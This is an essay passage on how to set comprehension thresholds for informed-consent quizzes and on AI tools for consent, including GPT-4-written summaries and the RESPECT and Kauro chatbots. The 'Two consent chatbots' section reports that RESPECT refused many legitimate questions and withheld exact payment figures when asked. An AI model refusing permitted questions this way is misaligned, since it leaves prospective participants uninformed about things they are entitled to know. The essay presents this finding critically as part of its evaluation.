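Researchers can instead base the threshold on how other people perform, as Pavlenko and colleagues did when they used the lowest score among first-language speakers. This avoids demanding more of second-language speakers than of anyone else. But if most people misunderstand a text, as these parents did, a threshold based on their scores will let others pass with the same misunderstandings.

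It makes more sense to start from the harm that each kind of mistake would do. Going ahead with someone who did not understand may harm them, and so may stopping someone who did. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, the tester should go ahead only if

probability that the person understood > harm of wrongly going ahead / (harm of wrongly going ahead + harm of wrongly stopping).

If going ahead when a person doesn't understand is as bad as stopping when they do, the probability that they understand has to exceed 50%. This is the "more likely than not" standard for Miranda waivers, although many people would consider it worse to question a suspect who doesn't understand than to delay questioning one who does. If going ahead wrongly is nine times as bad as stopping wrongly, as it might be for a risky drug trial with little benefit to the patient, the probability has to exceed 90%. For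 urgent treatment that a patient clearly wants, stopping may be the worse mistake, and a much lower figure is reasonable.

These figures are probabilities that a person understood, not quiz scores. A score of 80% may be strong evidence of understanding on a hard quiz but weak evidence on an easy one. The tester has to find out how scores relate to understanding, for example by interviewing a sample of people at each score. A pass mark of 80%, chosen because it sounds demanding, would also be hard to meet in practice, since even the best consent form in the trial by Emanuel and colleagues produced an average score of 79.3%.

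A person can also pass an overall threshold while misunderstanding a critical point, as in the example of the court notice. In the KidsZone quiz, 78.2% of parents knew how to have their child's data deleted, but only 32.4% knew that an arbitrator outside the courts would settle any dispute with a binding decision. Corrected for guessing, the second figure falls to about 10%. Of those who got this question wrong and retook the quiz, 68.5% got it wrong again.

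Arbitration is arguably the most consequential of the six topics because parents who agree to it give up the right to sue. A parent who missed only that question would still score 83% and pass.

Testers should decide before the test which terms are critical and require a right answer on each. For a consent form, these might include the most serious risk and the right to leave the study. Each term needs more than one question, so that few people pass by guessing. The list has to be short, because every extra term gives people who understand the text another chance to make a mistake.

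### AI as the checker

Writing good questions for every form takes time, so AI could make such checks much quicker to prepare. Bierer and colleagues list seven uses of language models in consent, including comprehension assessment and teach-back, in which people explain a text in their own words. So far, studies have mostly tested the tools themselves.

In *The use of large language models to enhance cancer clinical trial educational materials*, Gao, Varshney and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 turn consent forms for cancer trials into plain summaries and write multiple-choice questions about them. GPT-4 either summarized a form in one step or first extracted important sections, such as the risks and costs, and then simplified them. The second method produced slightly fewer errors and omissions.

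*AI meets informed consent* (Waters, 2025), an editorial about the study, reports that over 80% of those surveyed said a summary had improved their understanding of one trial, BROADBAND. The figure comes from 11 of 13 patients, so the true share could plausibly be from about 58% to 96%. An oncologist had edited the summary before the patients read it. The result is encouraging evidence that patients felt they understood the trial better, but the survey did not test whether any of them could name one of its risks.

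The quiz could have checked this, but patients did not take it. Crowd workers answered 1,335 of GPT-4's questions with the consent form in front of them, and their answers mostly agreed with GPT-4's. Comparing answers this way is a sensible method for finding questions that are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, but it can't show what patients know after reading a summary.

In *Informed consent in oncology clinical trials*, Schumacher, Sikov and colleagues (2017) gave 50 patients who had joined cancer trials a validated 14-question test of objective understanding. A similar test could show whether patients who read GPT-4's summaries understand more than patients who read the original forms.

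AI-written questions could help with shallow learning, because a model can produce a new version for every attempt. But if some versions are easier than others, the same threshold will be harder for some people to reach. To avoid this, staff could have the model write a large set of questions, try them out on readers and keep those of similar difficulty. Staff should also choose the critical terms themselves, because a model that leaves an exception out of a summary may also leave it out of the quiz, and everyone could then pass without knowing about it.

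A model could also grade people's own explanations, but its mistakes would matter more than in a research study because each one affects someone's consent. Suppose 30 of 100 patients misunderstand a serious risk, and the model grades 90% of answers correctly both for them and for the 70 who understand it. The model would catch 27 of the patients who misunderstood, miss three, and wrongly flag seven who understood. That would be a good result if a nurse then talked to all 34 flagged patients, but not if the clinic turned them away.

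### Two consent chatbots

A chatbot can also answer questions during the consent process. Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026), in *RESPECT*, describe a system that uses a language model to answer questions about a study of cognitive impairment. The system bases its answers on relevant material it looks up in the study's consent documents. A filter is meant to block questions the system should not answer, such as whether the person ought to take part.

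The researchers tested RESPECT with 100 questions it should refuse and 36 it should answer. It correctly refused 97% of the first group but answered only 69% of the second. It also avoided giving exact payment figures, even when someone asked for them. GPT-4, given the consent document directly, refused 90% of the inappropriate questions and answered all the legitimate ones. RESPECT is therefore safer when questions are inappropriate, but its refusals could leave people uninformed unless a member of staff can step in.

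Five members of the research team rated RESPECT's answers, giving average accuracy scores of 4.13 to 4.56 out of 5, depending on the topic. They already knew the material, as did the surgeons who rated ChatGPT's shoulder documents. No prospective participants took a comprehension test. Giorgi and colleagues say such a test is the next step, and cite research in which models did well on medical tasks on their own but did not help members of the public make better decisions.

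King, Barrick and colleagues (2026) took nearly the opposite approach in *Kauro, a graph-based chatbot for high-fidelity information transmission conversations*. Kauro follows a script that an ethics board has approved word for word, and uses no language model. The same choices always lead to the same messages. It can't invent a risk or leave one out, but it can't answer unexpected questions. Users can arrange to talk to staff at any point instead.

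Approved wording can still be hard to understand, as decades of research on police warnings have shown. Kauro therefore includes a quiz. In its first use, for research on rare genetic diseases, people have to answer all ten questions correctly before they can consent. If they make a mistake, Kauro gives them the right answers and another chance. Anyone who still doesn't pass has to speak to staff before joining the study.

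This is a humane way to handle failure, since it leads to a conversation rather than exclusion. But the 100% threshold is less strict than it sounds, because a person can pass by remembering answers they have just seen. The staff would learn more by recording the first attempt separately and using new questions for the second.

King and colleagues do not report any quiz results for Kauro. The high scores they cite come from an earlier pilot with a different tool, a commercial chatbot. Of the two tools, Kauro and RESPECT, only Kauro is built to check every participant's understanding, but there is no published evidence that people who use either one understand more. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to Kauro, RESPECT or an ordinary consent conversation, then giving everyone the same unfamiliar cases to solve, without showing them any of the answers beforehand.
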